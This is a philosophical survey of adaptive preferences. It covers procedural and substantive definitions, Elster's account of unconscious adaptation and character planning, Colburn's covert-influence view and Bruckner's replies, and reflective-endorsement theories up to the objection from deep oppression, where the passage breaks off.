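# Procedural and substantive definitions of adaptive preferences

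## What an adaptive preference is and what a definition has to settle

An adaptive preference is a preference shaped by the options a person has. People who cannot get something often stop wanting it, and people with few choices often come to prefer what they already have. The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in the early 1980s and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers and development economists have since applied it mostly to people living in poverty or under oppression, and they disagree about when such a preference should lose its usual authority.

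Many authors use the term "adaptive preference" only for the suspect cases. This report uses it in the broad sense, except when discussing a particular author's narrower use. Nearly everyone has adaptive preferences in the broad sense, because nearly everyone has limited options, so calling a preference adaptive does not in itself criticize it.

Much of the recent debate concerns one example. The philosopher David Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), describes a young woman in a highly conservative society, perhaps in South Asia, where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She also goes hungry, and prefers to. Richard Pettigrew, in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024), adds that the household has more than enough food for everyone, that her society heavily penalizes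 women who refuse the sacrifice, and that she values the sacrifice and will defend it. Should anyone treat her preference as evidence of what is good for her?

On a preference-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Without qualification, the theory implies that a woman who wants to eat little, and does eat little, is to that extent doing well. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), thought this absurd. He explained that deprived people may lose hope of change, or accept the established order as legitimate, and that wanting only what seems feasible spares them disappointment. A measure of satisfied desire then does not capture their deprivation, though they are as hungry as before.

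Sen proposed looking at functionings and capabilities instead. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve it. A woman who has plenty of food but eats little has the capability to be well nourished, whether or not she uses it.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) repeats Sen's figures from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, against 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness. The figures show how badly self-reports can miss deprivation. But they record judgements about health, not preferences, so they don't show what the widows would have chosen if they had had more food.

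The woman's preference might also be poor evidence of her good for a less sinister reason, one that doesn't involve adaptation. Sen separates a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of whatever goals she has, including goals for other people. If the woman simply cares more about her sons than about herself, her preference is good evidence of her goals but weak evidence of her well-being.

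Her case seems different because the preference doesn't seem to be really hers. Autonomy here means acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* puts it. The philosopher Natalie Stoljar uses "autonomy deficit" for the respect in which a preference, or a choice based on it, is less than fully the person's own.

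### A preference over what?

We need to be sure that a preference is adapted before asking what is wrong with it. Enoch thinks the literature has been careless about this, and he proposes asking what the preference is a preference over.

Suppose a teenager wants most of all to compose great music, and ranks philosophy second and law third. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose but could be a decent philosopher, so she goes into philosophy. She has settled for her second choice, and her ranking hasn't changed. Her preference would have adapted only if she had come to rank philosophy above composing, so that she would choose philosophy even if she gained the talent to compose.

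On Enoch's account, a preference is adapted only if someone changes how they rank the same options because they have learned what is feasible. Becoming content is not enough. Enoch cites work by Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomies, who report more well-being than they had anticipated, and more than patients with temporary ones. They would still prefer to live without a colostomy if they could, so their ranking hasn't changed even though their feelings have adapted.

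Much of what passes for adaptation may instead be a choice among bad options. John Stuart Mill, writing in 1859, noted that the women in Mormon polygamous marriages had entered them voluntarily. A woman who agrees to become a man's third wife may prefer that to staying unmarried among the Mormons, but her choice doesn't show how she would rank it against marriage in a more equal society. Enoch argues that if she is choosing the best of bad options, outsiders who take that option away and change nothing else add insult to injury. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a Virginia Tech thesis, describes a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter because she cannot feed her and believes that the girl will survive only with a financially stable husband. The mother knows that child marriage does harm and does not think it good. The thesis disputes the common practice of counting forced trade-offs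 like hers as adaptive preferences.

In her 2011 book on development work, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Serene Khader calls the mistake of reading a constrained choice as a settled preference "psychologizing the structural." But she allows that some people whose preferences are adaptive in her narrower sense choose rationally, and that outsiders should then change only their conditions. Ann Cudd, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks why anyone would call such preferences adaptive when the fault lies in the conditions. Her objection is hard to answer if a preference is a ranking that includes options the person lacks.

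A real penalty can also make a preference look adapted when it isn't. Pettigrew imagines a gay man from a religious community that would expel him for a relationship with a man. He might prefer a relationship with a woman plus his place in the community to a relationship with a man plus expulsion. He is comparing two bundles, and his preference between men and women may not have changed. That preference has adapted only if he would prefer the relationship with a woman whatever happened to his membership. Expulsion may be thoroughly unjust, but that alone does not make his response an adaptation.

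False beliefs are harder to classify. Enoch's example is a low-paid Walmart employee who believes he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, though nobody in his family has gone to college, and who bases his political choices on that belief. He has the facts wrong, which is common and need not have anything to do with which options are feasible. But a belief can itself be an adaptation. The fox thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, and he has no evidence about their taste. Enoch counts this as a genuine case of adaptive preference, since being unable to reach the grapes still changes the fox's preference, through wishful thinking. He is not sure what to say about the Walmart employee.

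The famous example of the undereating woman is ambiguous. If she would eat her share were it not for her neighbours' disapproval, she is avoiding a social penalty. She may also, as Begon notes following Khader, want well-fed children because they can look after her later. Her preference has adapted in Enoch's sense only if she would prefer going hungry to an equal division that carried no penalty, and has this preference because equal division was never open to her. Enoch himself says that this is not obviously the most natural reading of the case, but philosophers mostly stipulate it.

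Philosophers can stipulate that a preference in an example is adaptive, but in real cases this has to be established from evidence. A person's choices show only how she ranks the options she has, and Enoch warns that finding out more may require an unacceptably intrusive inquiry. Statistical evidence is also hard to interpret. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, discusses Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. Deprivation might have lowered their ambitions, but unless the measure of opportunity captured every cost of staying on, some might have left because their families needed the wage. Robeyns accepts that adaptation is real, but also quotes David Clark's verdict, from development studies,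 that the evidence gives it "only limited support".

### Two uses of "procedural" and "substantive"

Procedural and substantive definitions differ on what makes an adapted preference defective. On a procedural definition, the defect lies in how the preference arose or how the person holds it, whatever its content. On a substantive definition, the defect lies in what the person prefers, judged by a standard of basic human good.

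The terms "procedural" and "substantive" also name theories of autonomy. On a procedural theory, a person can autonomously value anything, as long as the right process or structure lies behind it, typically some capacity to reflect on her motives and revise them. A substantive theory adds conditions on her values, her view of herself or her circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong versions, on which nobody can autonomously prefer subservience, from weak versions, which don't rule out any particular preference but may require self-respect or a sense of one's own worth.

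Substantive definitions of adaptive preference often don't go with substantive theories of autonomy. Khader's definition is substantive, because it picks out preferences inconsistent with basic flourishing, but she denies that those preferences are deficient in autonomy. Someone could accept her definition and hold a purely procedural theory of autonomy. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), Rosa Terlazzo offers what she calls an indirect substantive account of autonomy, which sets requirements for the options a person has but not for the one she prefers. Begon calls her own view "substantive proceduralist". Because "substantive" can describe different parts of a view, it is safer to check exactly what an author is judging.

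### Where the defect might lie

Two questions distinguish the positions better than the labels "procedural" and "substantive" do. The first is whether the defect lies in the preference's history, the structure of the person's mind, her circumstances or the content of the preference. The second is whether identifying the defect requires a moral judgement, which here includes a judgement about what is just or what is good for people.

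| Where the defect lies | No moral judgement needed | Moral judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| History | An unconscious process changed the preference (Elster) | Injustice shaped the preference (Enoch) |
| Mental structure | The person's own higher-order desires reject the preference (Harry Frankfurt) | The person lacks a proper sense of her own worth (weak substantive theories of autonomy) |
| Circumstances | The person had few options, whatever their value | The person lacked options of sufficient value (Terlazzo) |
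| Content | The preference is irrational in what it aims at (Anita Superson) | The preference conflicts with central human goods (Martha Nussbaum) or basic flourishing (Khader) |

Some views belong in more than one row. Khader, for instance, also requires that the preference formed in bad conditions. The number of options alone is included mainly for completeness, since offering someone ten starvation diets does not widen their choice.

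The case of the undereating woman gives some support to nearly every row of the table, which is partly why it does little to decide between them. Going hungry harms her however she came to prefer it, which suggests that the problem is the content of her preference. But other self-denying preferences seem just as suspect even when their content is harmless. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew imagines a host who presses an ornament on a visitor because a bullying family punished the host for wanting anything of their own. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong to take the gift. Generosity is admirable in other people, so the problem must be how the host came to have this preference.

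A definition that avoids moral judgement is attractive because people who disagree about the good life could apply the same test, and nobody would have to tell the woman that her values are mistaken. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, grants that procedural accounts promise these advantages but argues that the accounts fail. Enoch sees no reason to want neutrality at this stage. He thinks that whether a preference is someone's own is not yet a political question, and he allows considerations of justice to affect the answer.

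### What a definition is for

Pettigrew separates three purposes for identifying adaptive preferences. Theorists of well-being need to know whether satisfying an adaptive preference makes a person better off. People who combine preferences into a group decision need to know whether to leave some out. Anyone considering whether to stop a person from acting on her adaptive preference needs to know whether the usual presumption against interference still holds. Pettigrew leaves open whether the same class of preferences should be discounted for all three purposes, and there are reasons to doubt that it should.

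Begon distinguishes two kinds of adaptive preference in her discussion of Indian widows. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is irrational and a poor guide to the person's interests, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what the person is entitled to. A widow who expects no improvement and puts her children's meals first may be judging her interests quite well, but that does not mean a health ministry should put widowers ahead of her because they complain more. Her preferences can be a good guide to her interests and a poor guide to her entitlements only if entitlements depend on something besides welfare. A welfarist derives what people are owed directly from their interests, so on that view a reliable guide to her interests is also a reliable guide to her entitlements.

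Whether a choice contributes to a person's well-being is also a separate question from whether others may interfere with it. Enoch distinguishes non-alienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, from sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter. He thinks that when the woman gives away her dinner again, the choice adds none of the value that comes from authoring one's own life, and that this kind of deficit can weaken the case against interfering. Still, forcing her to eat would take the decision out of her hands, and her sovereignty counts against that even if her preference is not fully her own.

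Discounting preferences too readily also does harm. Pettigrew points out that if every adaptive preference lost its protection, very little of what anyone does would be safe from interference. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, worries that wrongly discounting someone's preference risks discounting her as a moral agent. Enoch replies that a judgement about a preference's autonomy implies nothing about the agency of the person who has it, and that the fault lies with whoever put her in that situation. His reply is logically correct, but it will not much comfort a woman whom officials have overruled by mistake. How much such mistakes matter depends on what the judgement is used for. An official who sets food rations can discount too many requests for less food and do fairly little harm, because a woman who does not want the extra food can leave it. A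 mistake by a court that overrides her refusal is more serious because she cannot opt out in the same way.

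## Elster and Colburn on preferences formed without the agent's awareness

Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences is based on how a person came to have a preference. An official might use this approach to set a preference aside without criticizing the person's values. Elster published the account in a 1982 chapter, *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants*, and developed it in a book, *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016).

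Elster was arguing against utilitarianism and any other theory that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone shuts the fox out of the vineyard, a utilitarian finds no loss of welfare, because the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced that he would never get them, so it is hard to justify shutting him out by pointing to his preferences.

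### The process behind the fox's back

Wanting many things that one can't have is hard to live with. On Elster's account, this tension can go away without the person deciding anything. The fox wants the grapes, learns that he can't reach them, and is frustrated. Something like a drive then makes him value the grapes less, until the frustration subsides. Elster links this to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, and describes it as a causal process that takes place "behind my back". He reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences formed this way, so his use of it is much narrower than the broad one.

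People can also become content on purpose. Someone may notice that she is frustrated, understand why, and change her wants so that she can satisfy more of them. Elster calls this character planning. He associates it with Stoic, Buddhist and Spinozist philosophy, and he thinks wants a person shapes this way can be fully autonomous.

Elster uses the example of a missed promotion to distinguish adaptive preferences from character planning. If the disappointed man comes to think that the top job was never worth having, his preference has adapted. If he changes his way of life to enjoy the leisure that a less prestigious job allows, he is planning his character. He might also tell himself that his superiors fear his ability. Elster classes that as wishful thinking, because it distorts the man's view of the facts rather than his view of what is worth wanting. By this standard the fox is an awkward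 example of adaptive preference because, as Elster points out, the fox in the French version of the fable misperceives the grapes as too green.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning, precommitment and manipulation. A farm labourer who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he has learned what city life is like, and moving back would not by itself undo that preference. If he has only resigned himself to the city, moving back would restore his old preference. In precommitment, the preference comes before the restriction, as when a couple marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. In manipulation, other people deliberately change what someone wants. Elster accepts that rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but he thinks the subjects adapt because they find frustration intolerable. His definition therefore fits some familiar cases of oppression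 poorly. If a woman's elders deliberately trained her to prefer going hungry, his account classes that as manipulation, even though her preference may look the same as an adaptive one.

### Recognizing adaptation from the outside

Elster expects adaptation and character planning to have somewhat different results. Adaptation tends to overshoot, so people want even less than they could have. It also usually works by downgrading the options people can't have, whereas character planning aims to upgrade the ones they can. A man in a less than perfect marriage might dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. These are only tendencies, so Elster thinks one generally has to look at how the want formed.

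Since direct evidence about that is usually unavailable, he offers two indirect tests. One is freedom to do otherwise. If someone wants to do a thing, is free to do it, and knows she is also free not to, then necessity can't have shaped her want. This inference seems too strong. A woman might come to prefer small meals when she has no choice, and keep that preference out of habit long after food becomes plentiful. Her present freedom shows that necessity no longer sustains the preference, but necessity may still have produced it.

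The other test compares a person's rankings under two different sets of options. Write *x* P₁ *y* if she strictly prefers *x* to *y* when she has the first set, and *x* P₂ *y* if she does when she has the second. Elster tentatively proposes the condition that there should be no *x* and *y* for which both *x* P₁ *y* and *y* P₂ *x*. A strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but a strict preference may not reverse.

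Elster illustrates the condition with a man who, while free, prefers being a civilian to being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner to being a guard. Once inside the camp, he prefers being a guard to being a civilian, and being a civilian to being a prisoner. Losing his freedom has reversed two of his strict preferences, so he fails the condition. If he had become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked being a guard last, Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

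The reversal test doesn't quite match Elster's own definition. Someone who deliberately trains himself to like country life, and comes to strictly prefer it to the city life he can't afford, also fails the test, even though he planned the change in his character and none of it happened without his awareness. Elster would say that he has come to value the available option more than he needed to, but that objection is to the result, not the process.

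### Autonomy as a residue

Elster's case against utilitarianism relies heavily on autonomy. He imagines that before the Industrial Revolution people in Britain preferred their way of life to any industrial alternative. Industrialization then raised their wants faster than their means of satisfying them. They ended up less satisfied, though they would now hate to go back and would like even more of the new goods. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to say they should have stayed as they were. Elster finds this unacceptable. The new frustration came with a release from adaptive preferences, and he argues that a large gain in autonomy must sometimes count for more than a small loss of welfare.

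Elster doesn't define autonomy. In the chapter he admits that he has no criterion for autonomous wants. He can list many mechanisms that produce non-autonomous wants, but he can't say with confidence that all other wants are autonomous. In the book he describes autonomy as being for desires what judgement is for belief. He considers defining autonomous desires as those that a person has deliberately chosen, acquired or modified, but rejects the idea. For the purposes of the book he treats autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning whatever is left after he excludes the desires produced by the mechanisms on his list.

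Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, objects that this makes Elster's account circular. Elster says that adaptive preferences are bad because they undermine autonomy, but he defines autonomy as what remains once adaptive preferences and the like are removed. Together, these claims don't explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences. Colburn grants that someone might work out a positive account of autonomy by studying the remaining desires, but that person would already need some understanding of why the discarded desires were bad.

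Elster describes the mechanisms on his list as irrational, so he could avoid the circularity by saying that this is what makes them bad. Whether adapting is irrational is a separate dispute. But if irrationality is all that is wrong with the mechanisms, autonomy no longer helps explain why they are bad, and Elster needs autonomy for his verdict on the Industrial Revolution. He also has little to say to a critic who denies that adaptation and autonomy conflict, as Sandven (1999) does in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*.

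### Three attempts at the contrast with character planning

A good account of the defect in adaptive preference formation should also explain why character planning doesn't share it. Both processes change what people want because of what they believe they can get. Colburn finds in Elster's writing three ways to tell them apart, and thinks each one fails.

Elster sometimes calls adaptation a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with what people bring about by conscious strategies. Colburn replies that character planning has causes too. Elster gives no argument that planning lets people escape physical determinism, and unless it does, planning is purely causal in any sense that adaptation is.

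The contrast might instead be between unconscious and conscious processes. Colburn objects that people rarely bring on their own hunger or cultivate a preference for sleep at the end of the day, so if acquiring a preference unconsciously were bad for autonomy, eating and sleeping would almost always be suspect. Elster could reply that hunger isn't an adaptive preference because it isn't a response to limited options. That reply distinguishes the cases, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences. If unconscious hunger isn't bad for autonomy, something other than unconsciousness would have to make unconscious adaptation bad.

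Elster also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, shape planned ones. Colburn reads this as a distinction between lower-order and higher-order preferences and gives two counterexamples. The first uses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's description of a wife who has learned to want to be obedient. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient preferences, and this higher-order preference may lead her to suppress the lower one unconsciously. Her preference for obedience might be an adaptation to a society that offers little to independent women. Yet Elster's proposal would by definition count her suppression as character planning, because a higher-order preference drives it. In the second counterexample, someone who is always hungry might consciously cultivate a taste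 for cheap food so that she can eat more. This is clearly planning, but a first-order desire drives it.

Colburn may be reading "drive" too literally as a low-ranking preference. In the chapter, Elster contrasts a drive with a *conscious* want or desire, so he may have meant an unconscious pressure rather than a preference. But then this proposal mostly restates the contrast between unconscious and conscious processes, and it has the same problem with hunger and sleep.

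### Covert influence

Colburn's repair starts with the definition of autonomy that Elster lacked. Autonomy, he says, consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. A person decides for herself to the extent that she meets two conditions:

- **Endorsement:** she is disposed, if she reflects on what values to pursue in her life, to judge some things valuable.
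- **Independence:** her reflection is free, or would be free if she reflected, from factors that limit how far she is deciding for herself.

The endorsement condition requires only a disposition. Colburn describes a woman with talents for both genetics and the piano who goes into cancer research without consciously weighing the two. She knew the alternatives and could have explained her choice if asked, so her way of life counts as an implicit endorsement.

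As it stands, the independence condition is close to empty, because it rules out whatever stops people from deciding for themselves without saying what that is. Gerald Dworkin, an earlier theorist of autonomy, had asked for a principled way to separate influences such as hypnosis and subliminal messages from ordinary education and persuasion. Colburn separates them by whether the influence is covert. An influence on a commitment is covert if it explains the commitment but would not explain it if the person knew about the influence. An influence that merely happens to be hidden doesn't count as covert. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

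Colburn borrows his main example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice-cream during a film. People who arrived with no interest in ice-cream want some at the interval, and if asked why, they will probably talk about how good ice-cream is. An observer who knows about the frames will ignore these answers, because the frames caused the desire. If the audience finds out, some may still want ice-cream and find their own reasons for wanting it. Others may disown the desire and experience it as an unwanted craving. In both cases, one can no longer say simply that they want ice-cream because the cinema induced the desire. The influence was therefore covert, even though the technique itself need not be a secret.

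Colburn thinks that forming a preference without being aware of the process undermines autonomy, because people's own account of their commitments normally has some authority. If he says that he plays the harp because playing it well is valuable, someone else explaining his commitment will usually mention that belief too. When a cult has brainwashed a recruit, a good explanation of why she joined leaves out her story about seeing the light. Something she couldn't have known about explains her commitment, so she didn't decide on it for herself.

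The fox fits the same pattern. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, while observers explain his indifference by his unconscious downgrading of what he can't reach. If he realized that he thought the grapes sour only because they were out of reach, he could no longer explain his preference by their sourness. Character planning is never covert in this sense, because the planner is aware that she aims to fit her wants to her options. Her methods, however, can be covert. Someone who can't change her own wants might hire an expert in hidden persuasion to do it for her, and Colburn still counts this as character planning because she made the decision openly.

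The argument about the fox depends on his believing that the grapes are sour, and it is hard to keep believing this after noticing that one has no evidence for it. A change in taste can more easily survive awareness of its cause. Someone who realizes that she lost interest in sailing because she could never afford a boat may remain uninterested, and the price of boats will still explain why. On Colburn's definition, nothing covert has happened to her. His account therefore works best for the deluded fox of the French fable, whom Elster would class as a wishful thinker, and less well for someone whose tastes have changed. Colburn's claim that adaptive preference formation is always covert looks false unless he defines adaptation in a way that excludes her.

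The undereating woman's preference may or may not result from covert influence. Perhaps she thinks that women need less food than men, and would stop thinking so if she saw that she believes it only because the men take most of the food. That influence is covert. But she might instead say that she has taught herself to want little because women in her society get little, in which case nothing is hidden from her. The philosopher David Zimmerman calls the conscious elimination of desires under such severe limits self-abnegation, and he worries that Elster can't distinguish it from ordinary character planning. Colburn's test can't distinguish them either. Colburn could still deny that she is autonomous, since freedom from covert influence may not be enough for independence, but he would need to say what else independence requires.

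### Bruckner's reply

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, a reply published the same year, Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn has failed to show that anything is wrong with preferences that arise through covert influence. He suspects that part of the problem is that Colburn's discussion of the ice-cream case relies on an ambiguity between causal reasons, which bring a preference about, and justificatory reasons, which count in its favour.

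The single frames caused a moviegoer's desire for ice-cream, but they don't justify it. Her enjoyment of ice-cream and the hot evening may justify it, even if they had no part in causing it. She can therefore be right about what justifies her desire even if she is wrong about what caused it. Elster similarly points out that a man may believe out of wishful thinking that he is about to be promoted and also have excellent evidence that he is. So a hidden cause doesn't show that a preference is unjustified, or that satisfying it would be bad for the person.

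Colburn can answer that he never said it was. He objects that her reasons, however good, didn't lead her to the preference, so she wasn't the one who decided. This identifies something missing, but he still has to show that its absence is bad. He concedes that his account won't persuade anyone who rejects his conception of autonomy or doesn't consider autonomy an important ideal.

Bruckner also notes that Colburn ignores the difference between what first caused a preference and what causes someone to keep it. Bruckner says this doesn't affect anything major in his critique, but it matters a good deal for how to read Colburn's definition. Learning about the frames at the interval can't change what caused the moviegoer's desire an hour earlier, only why the moviegoer still has it. Suppose a boy takes up chess from an unconscious wish to please his father, and would have dropped it at once if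 he had noticed. Forty years later he plays because he loves the game. Only the origin of his preference was covert, and it would be strange to tell him now that chess isn't really his own pursuit. If covert influence is a defect, it is more plausibly a defect in what sustains a preference than in what started it.

Colburn's examples may also seem more damning than they should, because in most of them someone manipulates someone else. The cinema management bypasses its customers' judgement, which may wrong them even if they enjoy the ice-cream. Elster carefully distinguished adaptation from manipulation, and nobody manipulates the fox, so unease about what the cinema did is poor evidence that the fox's preference is defective.

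### Adding a repudiation condition

An obvious amendment is that a covert influence makes a preference defective only if the person would reject the preference on learning its cause. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic to this. The amendment handles some cases better. Covert influence would no longer make the chess player's preference for his hobby defective, or any other preference whose embarrassing origins the person wouldn't mind learning.

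However, the new condition alone determines which preferences are defective. Suppose Ana, Bea and Carla each want ice-cream because of the hidden frames, and then learn about the frames. Ana's desire disappears. Bea decides she would like some ice-cream anyway. Carla wishes her desire would go away, but it doesn't. On Colburn's original view, all three lacked independence before they found out, whereas on the amended view only Ana and Carla had defective preferences, since only they repudiate them.

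The condition about covert influence can be dropped without changing this result, because every preference that meets the repudiation condition already meets it. If someone would repudiate a preference on learning its cause, that cause can explain why she sincerely holds the preference only while she doesn't know about the cause, which is what Colburn means by covert. Even Carla fits, because she is left with a craving she disowns.

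The remaining test is whether she would endorse the preference if she knew where it came from. This is very close to Bruckner's own position. He asks people to reflect on both what they prefer and the process behind it. The test keeps something of Colburn's view, since a person who considers only the merits of ice-cream would never discover the problem. But it drops Colburn's explanation of the defect. Colburn held that covert influence prevents people from deciding for themselves, and that was as true of Bea as of Ana.

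The amendment also gives up an advantage that Colburn claimed over theories that rely on higher-order approval. The wife in Friedman's example might learn exactly how her upbringing made her want to be obedient, and approve because she thinks girls ought to learn obedience. She repudiates nothing, so her preference passes the amended test. On his original view, Colburn could object that covert influence may have shaped the ideal of obedience by which she judges her upbringing. He could restore this objection by requiring that her reflection on her upbringing also be free of covert influence. But he would then be treating covert influence as a defect in her standards whether or not she would repudiate them, and he would have to explain to Bruckner why it is a defect.

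## Reflective endorsement as the test

Colburn's dispute with Bruckner leaves open whether someone would endorse her preference if she knew where it came from. That question comes from an older family of views based on reflective endorsement. Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of her own preference when she reflects on it, or the approval she would give if she did. On these views, an adaptive preference keeps its authority if she approves of it in this way, however few options she had when she formed it, and outsiders don't need to decide whether she wants the right things.

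### Frankfurt and Dworkin on desires about desires

The reflective endorsement test goes back to a 1971 article by Harry Frankfurt on free will. Frankfurt separated first-order desires, such as a craving for a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or act on. He compared two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One hates his craving and struggles against it, while the other is happy with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Only the willing addict has made his desire his own, even though he couldn't have resisted it.

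Enoch treats reflective endorsement as one way to understand non-alienation. On this account, a preference that fits all of someone's higher-order desires is more fully hers than one she would rather not have.

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the 1970s. He added that the reflection itself has to be independent, so approval induced by a hypnotist doesn't count. He also said explicitly that the content of a preference doesn't affect whether it is autonomous, so someone can autonomously choose to live at another person's command. Later he stopped requiring people to identify with each of their desires, and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order preferences and either accept them or try to change them. This later view is less useful for sorting preferences, because the capacity belongs to the person and doesn't vary from one preference to another.

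One worry about the hierarchy is that second-order desires have causes too, so it is unclear why they should settle which desires are really someone's own. If every desire needs approval from a higher one, the series never ends, and if it stops somewhere, the highest desire has authority without any approval. The worry is acute for adaptive preferences because people's second-order desires can adapt before their first-order ones. Enoch points out that the fox may wish he didn't want the grapes while he still wants them. Adapting then removes a desire he already disowns and brings his desires into harmony, so on Frankfurt's test it may make him more autonomous.

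### Christman on how the preference arose

John Christman built on Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts by also considering how a preference formed. His test, proposed in the early 1990s, treats a person as autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

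This wording is too strict about unpleasant histories. Suppose a father bullied his son into practising the piano, and the son grew up to love playing. The son would have resisted the bullying, so on this test his love of the piano isn't autonomous, even though he now thinks it the best thing in his life. Christman's later theory avoids the problem by making autonomy depend on how the person regards the result. According to Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, Christman replaced identification with non-alienation. The son only has to be able to reflect on his love of music and how he came by it without feeling that it is foreign to him. Non-alienation is also easier to meet than approval. Someone may see nothing to admire in her competitiveness at cards and still recognize it as hers.

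In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) also conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires, and hoped his model could cover values and character traits. This matters for adaptation under oppression because a woman may judge her preferences by an ideal of female self-sacrifice. Christman can then ask whether she would feel alienated from the ideal itself once she understood how she acquired it, a historical question that Frankfurt's test does not cover.

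### Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences

Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), published two years before his reply to Colburn, defines an adaptive preference broadly, as one "regimented in response to an agent's set of feasible options". The definition covers people who form a new preference to suit their options as well as people who give up an old one. It doesn't require the process to be unconscious or the result to be bad.

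Bruckner argues that many of the preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. People's preferences ordinarily give them reasons to act, though other considerations can defeat those reasons. Past choices and experiences also influence preferences in general, and nobody disregards all preferences for that reason. Bruckner therefore presumes that adaptive preferences are rational until something shows otherwise. The person's own appraisal can defeat this presumption. A preference is worth pursuing if she endorses it on reflection, but not if she rejects it.

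Suppose a runner's knees give out and she takes up swimming. After a few years she would rather swim than run, even if surgery could restore her knees. Her preference is adaptive on Enoch's strict definition if she reversed her ranking because she could no longer run. But if she reflects on her life as a swimmer and approves of it, Bruckner sees no reason to discount her preference. Unlike Elster, he doesn't need to know whether she changed her tastes on purpose. Bruckner's criterion also gives no reason to discount the preference of the teenager who comes to rank philosophy above composing, if she is glad of the change. It does give a reason to discount the rejected law student's new contempt for lawyers, because when he thinks about it calmly, he can't find anything wrong with them.

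Enoch uses the same kind of case against Frankfurt. The teenager may prefer philosophy and also want to have that preference, but it is still a textbook adaptive preference. So endorsement doesn't show whether a preference is adaptive. Bruckner can agree, because he wants to know which adaptive preferences are worth pursuing, and he thinks hers is one of them. He is also asking about rationality rather than autonomy, and he doesn't think second-order preferences have a special role in instrumental rationality.

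Bruckner resists the objection that a gifted person who sets her aims very low, to spare herself disappointment, wastes her life even if she is pleased with her aims. If her talents determined which of her desires were worthy, her own appraisal would no longer settle the matter.

Bruckner has more trouble with the notion of reflection. People can reflectively endorse irrational things, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Requiring full information about every alternative would exclude such mistakes, but Bruckner thinks that is clearly too demanding. He leaves the right standard, somewhere in between, for later work.

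Ordinary reflection could also easily miss one kind of mistake. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some people who adapt change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. A man who wanted interesting work, and could only get dull work, might gradually come to mean less by "interesting". If he then asks himself whether his job is interesting, he will sincerely answer yes.

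The amendment in Bruckner's reply to Colburn helps with this by requiring people to reflect on the process behind a preference as well as its content. The man with the dull job might then notice that his standards slipped just after the better employers turned him down, but the amendment gives no guidance on what he should do about it. The swimmer can also trace her preference to a disappointment, and she may reasonably decide that this is no reason to give up swimming.

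### The objection from deep oppression

The undereating woman may endorse her preference as strongly as the swimmer endorses theirs. In a deep oppression case, someone fully endorses, at every level of reflection, a preference that oppression produced.

Friedman's example of an obedient wife who disapproves of her own reluctance to wash the dishes shows how the problem arises for hierarchical accounts of desire. If her higher-order desires determine which lower-order desires are her own, her obedience is authentic and her reluctance is not. Friedman thought the reverse was just as possible. A woman's frustration with the role she grew up admiring may express more of her own outlook than the principles by which she condemns that frustration.

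Friedman's wife still has some discontent. Without it she would be closer to Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses among its hard cases. Hill's wife buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants, and she is proud to serve him. If Friedman's wife has lost her reluctance too, the objection runs as follows:

1. The wife wants to obey her husband, and she approves of wanting this at every level of reflection, even when she considers how she came to want it.
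2. Her upbringing in an oppressive society produced her desire to obey, and it also produced the standards by which she approves of that desire.
3. If oppression produced both a preference and the standards by which someone approves of it, the preference is not fully her own.
4. If reflective endorsement is sufficient for autonomy, her desire to obey is fully her own.

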